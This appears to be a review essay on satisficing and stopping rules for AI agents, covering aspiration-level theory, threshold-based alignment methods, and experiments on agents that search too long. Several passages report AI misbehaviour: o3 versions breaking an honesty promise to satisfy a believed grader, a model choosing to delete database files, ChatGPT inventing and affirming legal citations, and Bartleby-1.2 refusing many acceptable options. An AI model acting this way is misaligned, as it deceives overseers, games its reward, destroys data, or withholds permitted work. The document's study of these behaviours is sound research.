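Suppose the level is 0.6 and the agent has tried action A eight times, averaging 0.5, and action B twice, averaging 0.4. A's value is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08, and B's is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. The agent tries B next, although B has done worse so far, because neither action is good enough and the agent has less evidence against B.

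Now suppose A averaged 0.7. Its value becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while B's is still −0.04, so the agent stays with A. A's larger share of trials now raises its value, since a long record of success counts for more than a short one. The same formula makes the agent favour less-tried options when nothing meets the level and well-tried ones when something does. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to animals that tend to prefer unpredictable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need, and reliable ones when it is above.

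An agent that has found a satisfactory action may miss a better one. If the aspiration level is 0.6 and A's average stays above it, the agent never tries B again, even if B's true average is 0.9 and its first two trials went badly by chance. Satisficing is meant to work this way, and whether the result is acceptable depends on the aspiration level.

The opposite problem arises if no action can reach the level. Suppose the true averages are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the level stays at 0.6. On average, each trial of A adds 0.1 to A's accumulated shortfall, and each trial of B adds 0.2 to B's. The agent always picks the action with the smaller accumulated shortfall, so it ends up trying A twice for every trial of B. It keeps spending a third of its trials on the worse action, however much evidence it gathers.

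Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule can be rewritten as a way of estimating payoffs. Adding the level to every value doesn't change which action comes out on top, and the result is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − share of trials) × level + share of trials × average payoff

In the first example, this gives 0.52 for A and 0.56 for B. The agent assumes an action it has hardly tried is roughly good enough, and revises this estimate as the action takes up more of its trials. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) had already connected these ideas in *Case Based Optimization*. Their theory of choosing by past cases needs a default value, which they also interpret as the aspiration level. A decision maker who reaches that level doesn't appear to experiment with new alternatives.

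Oddly, the agent's estimate for an action it has abandoned can drift back towards the aspiration level. In one simulation, two actions succeeded with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the level was 0.6. The program alternated between them for 100 steps and then followed its own estimates. It dropped the worse action, but its estimate for that action slowly climbed back towards 0.6. The agent still counts all the earlier trials, but it weights an action's average by that action's share of all trials and gives the remaining weight to the level. An action with 50 trials out of 100 and an average of 0.2 therefore has an estimate of 0.4. By step 1,000, those 50 trials are only 5 per cent of the total, and the estimate is 0.58. If the good action later got worse, the agent could then try the abandoned one again.

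### When the level is too high

Shinriki and colleagues then tested how much the choice of level matters. They ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They drew these probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses on average by not always choosing the best action.

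In one condition, the level was halfway between the true averages of the best and second-best actions. Only the best action meets such a level, so a satisficer that finds a satisfactory action has found the best one. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had proved earlier that regret stays below a fixed limit when the level lies between these two averages. In the simulations, the rule also had less regret than SAT-UCB+, which chooses among the actions that currently meet the level and explores if there are none. But setting the level this way requires knowing how good the two best actions are, and Stirling and colleagues said the agent would lack that knowledge.

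The other condition, which is closer to real ignorance, set the level at 1.0, which an action could reach only by succeeding every time. With this level fixed, regret grew linearly throughout the simulation, for the reason illustrated by the example with A and B. When the program adjusted the level from experience, regret was lower than with either the fixed level or SAT-UCB+.

The adjustment works by asking how much evidence there is against each of the other actions. It takes the action with the highest average so far, the leader, and calculates a level for every other action:

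level = leader's average + *w*/(1 − *w*) × (leader's average − other action's average), where *w* = exp(−*nD*)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the other action, and *D* measures how poorly the leader's success rate would explain the other action's results. With little evidence, *w* is close to 1 and the calculated level is very high. As evidence accumulates, *w* shrinks towards 0 and the level falls to the leader's average. The program uses the highest of these levels, capped at the original level.

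With averages of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, *D* is about 0.02. If the original level is 0.6, it stays there until the agent has tried B about 35 times. The level is 0.56 after 50 trials of B and 0.50 after 200, when the rule favours B over A only if A has had more than about 56 times as many trials. The agent would have spent a third of its time on B if the level had stayed at 0.6, but now it rarely tries B.

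This procedure covers only half of Simon's idea, because the level can fall below its starting point but cannot rise above it. If the starting level is too low, the agent keeps it and settles for the first action that meets it. A designer who is unsure should therefore start high, whereas with a fixed level, as in the earlier search problem, it is safer to err on the low side.

Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that the original level still comes from outside the model, that they haven't proved the adjustment is optimal, and that they tested it only on actions that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities. The results of a coding agent's attempts depend on one another and on what it has already changed, so the simulations are only weak evidence about how the adjustment would work for such an agent.

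### Several goals: aspiration adaptation theory

A chooser with several goals has to decide which aspiration level to lower when it can't meet them all. The economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory for this situation, at first with Heinz Sauermann in the early 1960s. The theory assumes the goals have no common unit, so the chooser never adds them into a single score.

The theory needs a grid, an urgency order and a retreat variable. The grid divides each goal into a limited number of steps, so the chooser's aspirations are always one point on it. The urgency order ranks the goals by how much the chooser wants to raise each one. The retreat variable is the goal whose level the chooser lowers when no option meets all the aspirations.

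The chooser starts from a set of aspiration levels. If no option meets them all, it lowers the retreat variable by one step and checks again. If an option does, it tries to raise the level for the most urgent goal by one step, then the next most urgent if that fails, and so on. When it can't raise any level, it stops and takes an option that meets the current ones.

Suppose an agent has to choose how to release a software update, and grades three plans from 0 to 4:

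| Plan | Security | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Staged release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Immediate release | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The agent starts with aspiration levels of at least 4 for security, 3 for reliability and 2 for speed, but no plan meets all three. If speed is the retreat variable, the agent lowers the speed level to 1, and the full review qualifies. It can't then raise any level, so it chooses the full review. If security is the retreat variable, the agent lowers the security level to 3, and the staged release qualifies. It can then raise the speed level to 3 before it has to stop, and it chooses the staged release. If it had added up the grades with equal weights, it would have chosen the immediate release.

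The urgency order can matter just as much. If every goal starts at a modest level of 2, an agent that puts security first ends up with the staged release, and one that puts speed first ends up with the immediate release. The retreat variable doesn't have to be the least urgent goal, and both it and the urgency order can change from one part of the grid to another. For example, a company might give up speed while its security is poor, but give up some security once its security is very good.

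Rules that weigh effort against quality need an exchange rate between goals. Selten's chooser avoids this difficulty because it only has to know which goal to lower next. The size of the steps still matters, because the designer who sets the steps in the grid is judging how much of one goal is worth giving up at a time. One step of speed might be an hour, while one step of security might be the difference between an encrypted and an unencrypted database.

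Selten also considered searches that use up a limited resource, such as time or money. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* reports that he distinguished aspiration levels the chooser can already reach, levels it might still reach and levels it can recognize as out of reach, and that the chooser gives up only the last kind. An agent following this rule wouldn't lower a standard just because one attempt failed. The paper also reports that Selten left open where the initial levels come from, the question that Stirling and colleagues pressed.

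### What students programmed

If people adjust their aspirations in this way, the programs they write might do so too. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2009) looked for signs of Selten's theory in agents written by computer science students. The students had two weeks to write an agent in Java, then learned how it compared with the others and had another week to improve it. Their grades depended on how well their agents performed.

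In one task, the agent had to buy a television. Prices across shops averaged 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit cost 15. The agent could go back to any shop it had visited. Weitzman solved this kind of search problem, and the best rule is to stop as soon as a price is 789 or lower, however many shops are left.

In the other task, the agent ran a monopoly and set the price and quality of its product in each of 50 periods. Two constants in the profit formula were unknown, but an agent could work out both from the results of the first two periods and then look up the best price and quality in a table prepared beforehand.

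*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs* gives results for 98 agents, 41 for the television task and 57 for the monopoly. None of them used the exact optimal solution. Three independent judges found the main elements of Selten's theory in about 72 per cent of the television agents and 77 per cent of the monopoly agents. These agents dealt with one variable before another, stopped working on a variable once its value was good enough, and often changed that threshold during the search. Some students were told to write an agent that maximized its result and others to copy their own way of deciding, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the television task.

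The finding describes what people write, and doesn't show that their agents performed well or that satisficing was the better choice. It is also less specific to Selten's theory than it sounds, because many kinds of search take variables in order and revise a threshold. Missing the exact optimum doesn't always matter, either. On average, about six of the 41 television agents used price alone, with rough cutoffs such as 800. A cutoff of 800 raises the expected total cost by less than 1 compared with the optimal 789, on a total of about 789, so a student who guessed 800 had almost nothing to gain from solving the equation.

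Rosenfeld and Kraus later extended the work to two negotiation problems, with five and six parameters, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (2011). They recommend the theory for agents that have to simulate or interact with people. For such agents, a model that makes the same compromises as a person may be more useful than one that finds the optimum.

### Thresholds for a language model's answers

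The students wrote their thresholds into ordinary code. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) instead applies them to a language model while it writes. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one criterion, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level. The model needs no retraining, so a user could in principle choose different levels for different tasks.

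A reward model, which is a separate network trained to score answers, supplies a score for each criterion. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the scores that the finished answer would get after each of them. It then makes a token more likely the better its estimated scores are:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

The number β controls how far the method may move from the original model. The weight λ depends on the threshold. If the answer is already expected to meet the harmlessness threshold, λ is zero and only helpfulness counts. Otherwise, λ rises until the expected harmlessness reaches the threshold. SITAlign has to compute λ for every token, so it uses a quick approximation.

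Chehade and colleagues chose the threshold through a small experiment. They generated answers to test questions, sorted them by their harmlessness scores, which ran from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so they set the threshold at −12. This is a practical reply to Stirling and colleagues, because a judge could recognize an acceptable answer without anyone having to find the most harmless one possible. The method does need a reliable judge and a decision about how many mistakes are acceptable. A threshold at which up to one answer in ten is harmful might be fine for a research demonstration but not for a public product.

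*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* mainly compares SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the criteria. On a set of safety questions, it reports that SITAlign improved helpfulness by 22.3 per cent, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the original model's. When humour was the criterion with a threshold, helpfulness improved by about 10 per cent. In each case the weighted method scored higher on the criterion with the threshold, as expected, because it kept optimizing that criterion after SITAlign had stopped.

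Raising the threshold made answers more harmless and less helpful. Harmlessness eventually levelled off, but helpfulness kept falling as the threshold rose further. GPT-4 both helped to set the threshold and judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether people would have chosen the same threshold.

SITAlign is only partly a satisficer. Like Simon's rule, it is indifferent to improvements in harmlessness above the threshold, but it keeps maximizing helpfulness and has no rule for ending a search. The threshold applies to the expected score, so an individual answer can still fall below it. SITAlign doesn't adjust its thresholds and has no way to decline the whole task, so a threshold that no answer could reach would push the model as far towards harmlessness as the approximation allowed.

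### Minimum levels and refusal

Selten's theory has a related gap. If every option is terrible, a chooser that keeps lowering its aspirations will eventually reach the bottom of the grid, where any option qualifies. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs* introduces Bartleby-1.2, a system that adds a minimum level for each goal. It can lower its aspirations no further than these minimums, and it rejects every option if each one falls below at least one minimum. Four of the paper's five authors work at Evercursion, which builds the system, and the fifth works at the insurer Allianz.

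The system is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that chooses among options without writing text. One part of the network reads the situation and grades each option from 0 to 4 on four goals. This part never receives the policy (the current aspirations, minimum levels, urgency order and retreat variable), so changing the policy can't change the grades. A second part compares the grades with the policy and picks an option or refuses.

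In one example, an agent managing a database runs into a permission error, and a faulty planner gives it two options. It can delete all the database files and start again, or crack the administrator's password. The minimum level is 3 for both system integrity and authorization. The network grades deletion 0 for integrity and password cracking 0 for authorization, so Bartleby-1.2 refuses both. A version of the model that had to pick one chose to delete the files.

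The operator writes the policy and can change it without retraining the model. Suppose suspicious traffic appears on a server during a busy shopping period. Under a policy that puts containment first, the system isolates the server. Under one that puts availability first, it keeps the server running but limits traffic, even though the description and the grades are the same. A person supplies the first set of levels, which is also how the system deals with the question Selten left open.

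To find out how much Selten's rules contribute, the authors trained several versions of the same small model on the same examples for the same number of steps. They compared them on two sets of security decisions:

| Version | 200-case test set | 352-case test set |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose one of the options | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| Can also refuse, but has no policy | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Can refuse, with the policy in its prompt | 85.5% | 78.1% |
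| Bartleby-1.2 | 81.5% | 83.0% |

A plain refusal option was enough for cases in which the policy stays the same. In both test sets, the version with a refusal option but no policy refused every time all the options were destructive. When one option was safe and the others were dangerous, it found the safe one in 87.5 per cent of cases in the larger set, compared with 71 per cent for Bartleby-1.2. It failed every pair of cases with the same description but different policies, which was unavoidable because it never received the policy.

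The version with the policy in its prompt is therefore the fairer comparison. It did better than Bartleby-1.2 on the smaller set, by a margin reported as statistically insignificant, and worse on the larger one. Results were also mixed for changes of policy, which are Bartleby-1.2's main purpose. When the operator's priorities changed, Bartleby-1.2 got both answers right in 47 of 48 pairs in the larger set, against 35 for the prompted version, but in only 15 of 30 in the smaller set, against 20. When the minimum levels changed, it did better than the prompted version in both sets.

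Bartleby-1.2 scored 81.5 per cent only after a bug was corrected. The smaller test set was finalized before training, but the model at first scored 51.5 per cent on it, below the version with no policy at all. The failures were traced to code that put the goals in alphabetical order and so matched them to the wrong grades. Correcting the order raised the score without any change to the model, but the higher score is no longer the result of a first attempt at an unseen test.

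The system's minimum levels make it very cautious. Among solvable cases with one safe option, it refused 29 per cent in the larger set and half in the smaller one. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, it refused 96 per cent of those in which every action broke a basic rule, while the version without a policy refused 45 per cent. But when one action was acceptable, it chose correctly only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the version without a policy. According to the paper, a grade of about 2.7 rules out an option when the minimum is 3, so a small grading error can exclude a good option.

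Grades that are too high are more dangerous than grades that are too low. The network gave a grade of 3.95 for system integrity, well above the minimum of 3, to an action that would have uploaded a dump of live user sessions. The paper's guarantee that options below a minimum will be suppressed applies to the grades the network produces, so it does not stop a harmful action that the network grades too high. The paper therefore recommends running the system on top of fixed restrictions that the model cannot override.

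Adjusting levels over several decisions was harder still. In a test with chains of three decisions, Bartleby-1.2 carried its adjusted aspirations from each step to the next. They drifted further from the correct ones at every step, and the average error grew from 0.32 to 0.78. It got all three decisions right in 43 per cent of the chains, compared with 46 per cent for a version that treated each decision separately and kept no aspirations. Some of this drift comes from having a network estimate the new levels. Selten's rules are simple enough for ordinary code in the harness to apply exactly, so the network would only have to do the grading.

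## The argument that current agents cannot satisfice

SITAlign and Bartleby-1.2 have thresholds because their designers put them there. An ordinary language-model agent has no such component, and some researchers conclude that it cannot satisfice at all. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers make current agents by maximizing a score, which is a single number.
2. A system made by maximizing also decides by maximizing.
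3. A maximizer stops only when stopping scores highest or when something outside it halts it.
4. Knowing when to stop therefore requires a separate mechanism, which current agents lack.

### Sarma's version

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the strongest case that current agents cannot satisfice. Sarma addresses the broader question of whether a system can be governed by norms, such as making a claim only when the evidence supports it, or ending an inquiry only when there is enough evidence. Sarma thinks that language models trained on human feedback cannot be governed this way, and that neither scale nor better training will change this.

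Part of the argument is that this kind of training combines every goal into a single number. A reward model learns to score answers from people's rankings of them, and that score has to cover accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety, because the method that adjusts the network can optimize only one number. In Sarma's example, accuracy contributes 100 points to the score and user satisfaction 10. The system will then give up accuracy whenever doing so brings 101 points of extra satisfaction. Sarma concludes that such a system has no real limits, only preferences with large weights. Trained refusals are also preferences of this kind, and users can sometimes overcome them with a cleverly worded prompt.

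The rest of the argument is about interruption. According to Sarma, a maximizer always produces its highest-scoring output, so if one path carries a heavy penalty, it switches to the next best path and continues. A real interrupt would have to stop the process directly when a limit is crossed, instead of comparing expected rewards. Sarma imagines an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating a course from meaningless readings, while a human pilot recognizes that something is wrong and overrides the autopilot.

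Sarma also rules out a monitor that decides when to stop by reasoning. It would rely on the same abilities it was meant to check, so it could fail along with them. Checking the monitor would take a second monitor, which would need a third. Sarma therefore thinks the interrupt must work without reasoning, as when a person's hand jerks away from a hot stove. A comparable device in engineering is the watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its software hangs.

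This regress shows that no monitor can guarantee its own reliability, but a monitor can still be useful. An agent can use tests that contain some mistakes and still judge correctly, most of the time, that a program works. The devices that escape the regress also can't judge quality. A watchdog timer resets the computer when the software sends no signal for a fixed period, whatever the software has achieved, so it is more like a budget than an aspiration level. Judging whether a summary is good enough requires reading it, which takes reasoning.

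Sarma's standard is also stricter than Simon's. Simon's rule can work with a single score, but Sarma would count a minimum score as a mere "metric threshold", so an agent could fail Sarma's test and still satisfice in Simon's sense.

### Hard choices and adequate results

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a related weakness in agents designed as optimizers, which involves incommensurable options. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone torn between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona with Gaudí's architecture may still be torn after Lisbon gets slightly cheaper. If the two had been equally good, the lower price would have settled the choice.

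Suppose an agent grades Lisbon 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona 5 for cost and 8 for architecture. With equal weights, both average 6.5, so the agent treats them as tied. If Lisbon's cost grade rises to 8.5, Lisbon wins by 6.75 to 6.5. An agent with a single score can find a preference or a tie, but it can't recognize a hard choice. Wang adds that it doesn't help to list every option that no other option beats on all counts, because one trivial advantage can keep an option on that list even when the choice between it and another is obvious.

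As a remedy, Wang suggests giving the agent several reasonable sets of weights and having it treat a choice as hard when they produce different winners. With weights of 60 per cent for cost and 40 for architecture, Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.2. With the weights reversed, Barcelona wins by the same margin. After Lisbon gets cheaper, it wins by 7.1 to 6.2 under the first set, but Barcelona wins by 6.8 to 6.4 under the second, so the agent still treats the choice as hard. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested whether it would work in practice.

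A satisficer doesn't need to rank the two cities. If both meet its standard, it books the one it considered first, which is fine for a holiday. But Wang also discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his elderly mother. A satisficer would make that choice the same way, without recognizing that it should perhaps stop and ask. Wang's problem therefore affects satisficers too, but it concerns whether an agent knows when to abstain more than whether it can recognize an acceptable result.

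People often judge work by whether it is adequate. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger can't reasonably complain that 20 was possible. Service contracts likewise set minimum levels of performance. Cranefield and Oren argue that accountable agents should reason in terms of satisficing, alone or combined with optimization, and that researchers have paid little attention to this in multi-agent systems.

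They also point out that the person judging the work may set a standard based on a mistaken idea of what is achievable. Standards therefore have to change as people learn what an agent can do, without becoming too lenient or impossible to meet. This is a good reason to give agents standards of adequacy, but a maximizer could meet those standards too. For example, a driver who always looks for the fastest route will usually meet a standard of arriving within 30 minutes, but the passenger has grounds for complaint if the driver runs red lights to save another two minutes.

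### What makes a system a maximizer

The argument depends on what counts as a maximizer. Any behaviour maximizes some function, such as one that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that a system can be described as a maximizer without pursuing any goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches, although it disputes Shah's conclusion. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his reasoning as technically sound but draws a closer link between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals than he does.

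On this loose definition, an agent that stops at the first acceptable answer is also a maximizer, because stopping there maximizes a function that gives 1 for doing so and 0 otherwise. Every agent would then decide by maximizing, but we could not infer from this when any of them stops. The argument works only if "maximizer" means an agent that carries out an optimization when it decides.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar line. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the optimizing. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on how it works inside,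 so we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

Researchers have begun the difficult work of looking inside agents' networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes, which decode information from a network's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the grid and multi-step plans. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with both. An agent that took the first route it found would need a map and a plan just as a maximizer would, so these results don't show whether the network compares routes.

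### From training score to decision

The argument is broadly correct that developers train agents by adjusting them towards a higher score. But "maximizing" describes the direction of the adjustments, and training need not reach the highest possible score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, notes that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, including disastrous ones.

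The larger question is whether the network itself tries to maximize the score after training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once a system is trained, its output no longer depends on the training objective. An ordinary language model can run without calculating a reward. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software either picks the most probable one or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

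Sarma describes this selection as reward maximization that cannot be interrupted. But the software compares the probabilities of tokens, not the values of outcomes, and one of those tokens ends the reply. If all of an agent's tests have just passed and it has written a short report, that token may well be the most probable, in which case selecting the highest number makes the agent stop.

Turner explains why training for a reward needn't produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it, and none of this has to involve thinking about reward. Now suppose the robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching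 red objects, so we can't tell from a high training score whether the robot learned to pursue reward, the goal, or red objects.

Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. Sarma uses this to explain why people can be governed by norms even though evolution optimized them. People carry out mechanisms that evolution shaped, Sarma argues, but these mechanisms run by their own logic and don't track reproductive success. The same description could fit a trained network, which got its weights from training and now runs on its own. Sarma replies that in current AI systems, maximizing an objective determines every internal step, but that is the claim in dispute, and the training method doesn't establish it.

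Defenders of the argument have better replies. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's essay also leaves out training that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so further training could strengthen its reasoning about them. A network may also learn to run its own search, and some systems have search built in. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that searches through possible futures when making decisions. Wang accepts that a language model may not optimize over real options, but says developers still use a single score during training to settle trade-offs between objectives.

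The best evidence that training can lead a model to pursue its score comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

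They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about matters such as quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders.

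These results support a limited form of the claim that training by maximizing leads to deciding by maximizing. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that varies with context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Following a grader's preference also doesn't require comparing every option. If a model cares about what the grader rewards, it should stop early when it believes the grader rewards stopping early. Such a model would still have a stopping rule, although the rule would depend on its beliefs about the grader, which might be wrong.

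An earlier experiment suggests that models often don't maximize even when given a clear goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked within the limits of a run, but the measurements were noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block would typically be off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2.

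Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could measure blocks when that was its only job. They used the result to work out how tall its towers would be if it made full use of this ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are modest. Most models fell short on at least some of the tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close to 1, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight. The findings count against the idea that training automatically produces maximizers. They are not evidence of satisficing either, because a model may stop measuring without checking whether its estimate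 meets any standard.

### When stopping scores highest

Even a maximizer can stop by itself if its score includes a penalty for effort, as the optimal search rules do. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. Once the tests pass, another step would only lower its score, so stopping scores highest. From the outside, this agent looks like a satisficer whose standard is that all the tests pass.

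A defender of the argument could reply that an agent is rarely certain it has succeeded, so if hidden tests decide the score, it can always raise its chance of passing by checking again. A penalty for each step also handles this case, because the agent stops once another check would raise its expected score by less than the penalty. Without a penalty, the agent will continue as long as another check might help. The argument is therefore right about agents trained on scores that ignore effort, at least if those agents do maximize the score.

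The single number is also less of an obstacle than Sarma suggests. In Sarma's example, satisfaction can make up for inaccuracy because the score adds the two. A designer could instead give 1 point only to answers that are both accurate and satisfying, so satisfaction could not make up for a false statement. A trade-off remains when the agent is unsure, because it might accept a slightly higher risk of error for a much better chance of pleasing the user. Sarma is therefore right that accuracy is not an absolute limit. But Simon's satisficer also has to act on uncertain estimates, unless it insists on options that are sure to be satisfactory.

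Stirling and colleagues would still object to calling such an agent a satisficer. In their view, adding a penalty for computation to a score is a form of constrained optimization, and the result is optimal by a modified criterion. This is a fair point about how the agent decides, and under Simon's definition it matters whether the agent compares results with a standard. But an agent that stops because stopping scores highest can still determine when to stop without a separate mechanism.

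### Stopping from outside the model

If a network lacks a good stopping rule, the harness can supply one, as Claude Code does when it checks a user's condition after each turn. Sarma responds to this kind of proposal by arguing that a filter or other outside control manages the system without governing it from within, and that needing such a control confirms that the optimizer has none of its own.

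This reply is reasonable if the question is about the network. Someone who moves the same model to a simpler harness will lose the stopping rule, and a developer who wants a model to recognize a finished job in any harness will have to train it to do so. But a user who wants a program repaired runs the whole system, and that system can satisfice. Sarma leaves open whether a component that doesn't optimize could provide a real interrupt when combined with one that does. The claim that current architectures lack a stopping mechanism is therefore too broad, since many agents already run inside harnesses that have one.

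The harness works best when code can check the standard. For a request such as "write a good summary", it usually has to use a model to judge the result, and that model has had the same kind of training as the agent. If the model judges poorly, the harness may stop the agent too soon or keep it working on a summary that was already good enough.

### Impossible, or not yet reliable

The argument does not prove that current agents cannot satisfice. It depends on the unproven assumption that every network trained on a score also decides by maximizing that score. Even if that were true, a maximizer could stop at a good point if its score accounted for effort. Sarma's proof applies to systems in which maximizing an objective determines every step, but it does not show that language-model agents work this way.

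The failures of current agents don't show that they cannot satisfice, either. Sarma discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT to verify the decisions, it said they were real. Sarma takes this to show that the system had to keep producing text because it could not stop for lack of evidence. But when a person goes on without evidence, Sarma treats it as a lapse by someone who could have stopped. Sarma treats the two cases differently because of a view about how people and ChatGPT work inside, so ChatGPT's failure can't also be evidence for that view.

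A more modest claim is still defensible, that the usual training does not ensure an agent will stop at the right time. If the score ignores wasted effort, training does little to discourage it. If graders reward confident answers, an agent may learn to give one when it should abstain. The stopping rule it learns may work on tasks like those in training and fail on others. The claim may hold for some models but not others, and developers can try to train models to stop well. Testing whether the claim holds for a particular agent requires experiments that count both going on too long and stopping too soon as mistakes.

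## Experiments on agents that go on too long or stop too soon

An agent that keeps searching in vain may not have noticed that the search is failing, in which case it needs better judgment. Or it may have noticed, and need something that turns its judgment into a decision to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested agents with a search tool that the researchers could deliberately make fail, to tell these cases apart.

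### A search tool that stops working

The agents answered questions that required facts from two paragraphs. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, including the two with the facts. An agent could search the library, look up a keyword in the current article or submit an answer. It could take at most eight actions, including the answer, and got no credit if it used them all without answering.

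When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library. Depending on the test, the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. Giving up at the first useless result is a mistake if the tool is about to recover, but never giving up wastes the whole budget if it isn't.

After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the model whether the latest result was useful or useless. On other copies, they asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered at once. The agent's own conversation contained none of these questions or replies, so they could not affect what it did next. The researchers could then compare each agent's judgments and estimates with its actions.

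Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents, and those whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of these agents also usually recognised useful results. When they first found one of the two paragraphs they needed, four of the models called it useful in 77 to 98 per cent of cases, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 57 per cent. But Search-R1, a model trained to search, also called 89 per cent of real results useless.

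Yet after calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each stopped to answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so on 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. On the rest, the agents nearly always searched until the budget ran out. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the same 284 questions.

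Two of the three models usually kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured doing so, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Overestimating the benefit of more searching could explain why Qwen3-8B continued, since it did overestimate its chances if it went on, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of the other two.

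The agents' extra searches are easier to justify under the original prompt, which mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor any penalty for using them. As far as an agent could tell, another search might help and had no downside. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried prompts that included the missing information.

### Comparing agents at the same step

To judge the effect of these prompts, the researchers needed to know what made an agent stop, which its success rate doesn't show. An agent that always answers on its sixth action may succeed as often as one that answers after five useless results, but the first agent will stop at the wrong time when conditions change.

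Testing whether agents answer more often after a longer run of useless results doesn't show whether they are responding to the evidence either. If the tool fails from the start, the run gets longer with every step, so an agent that only counts steps will also answer more often after longer runs. In a simulation, an agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.50 on such a measure, and one that answered after five useless results scored +0.44.

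Zhang and colleagues solved this by comparing different histories at the same step. Suppose two runs have each produced four results. In one, the agent called all four useless. In the other, it called the second useful and the last two useless. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should be more likely to answer in the run with four. An agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline should be equally likely to answer in both. The researchers measured the difference:

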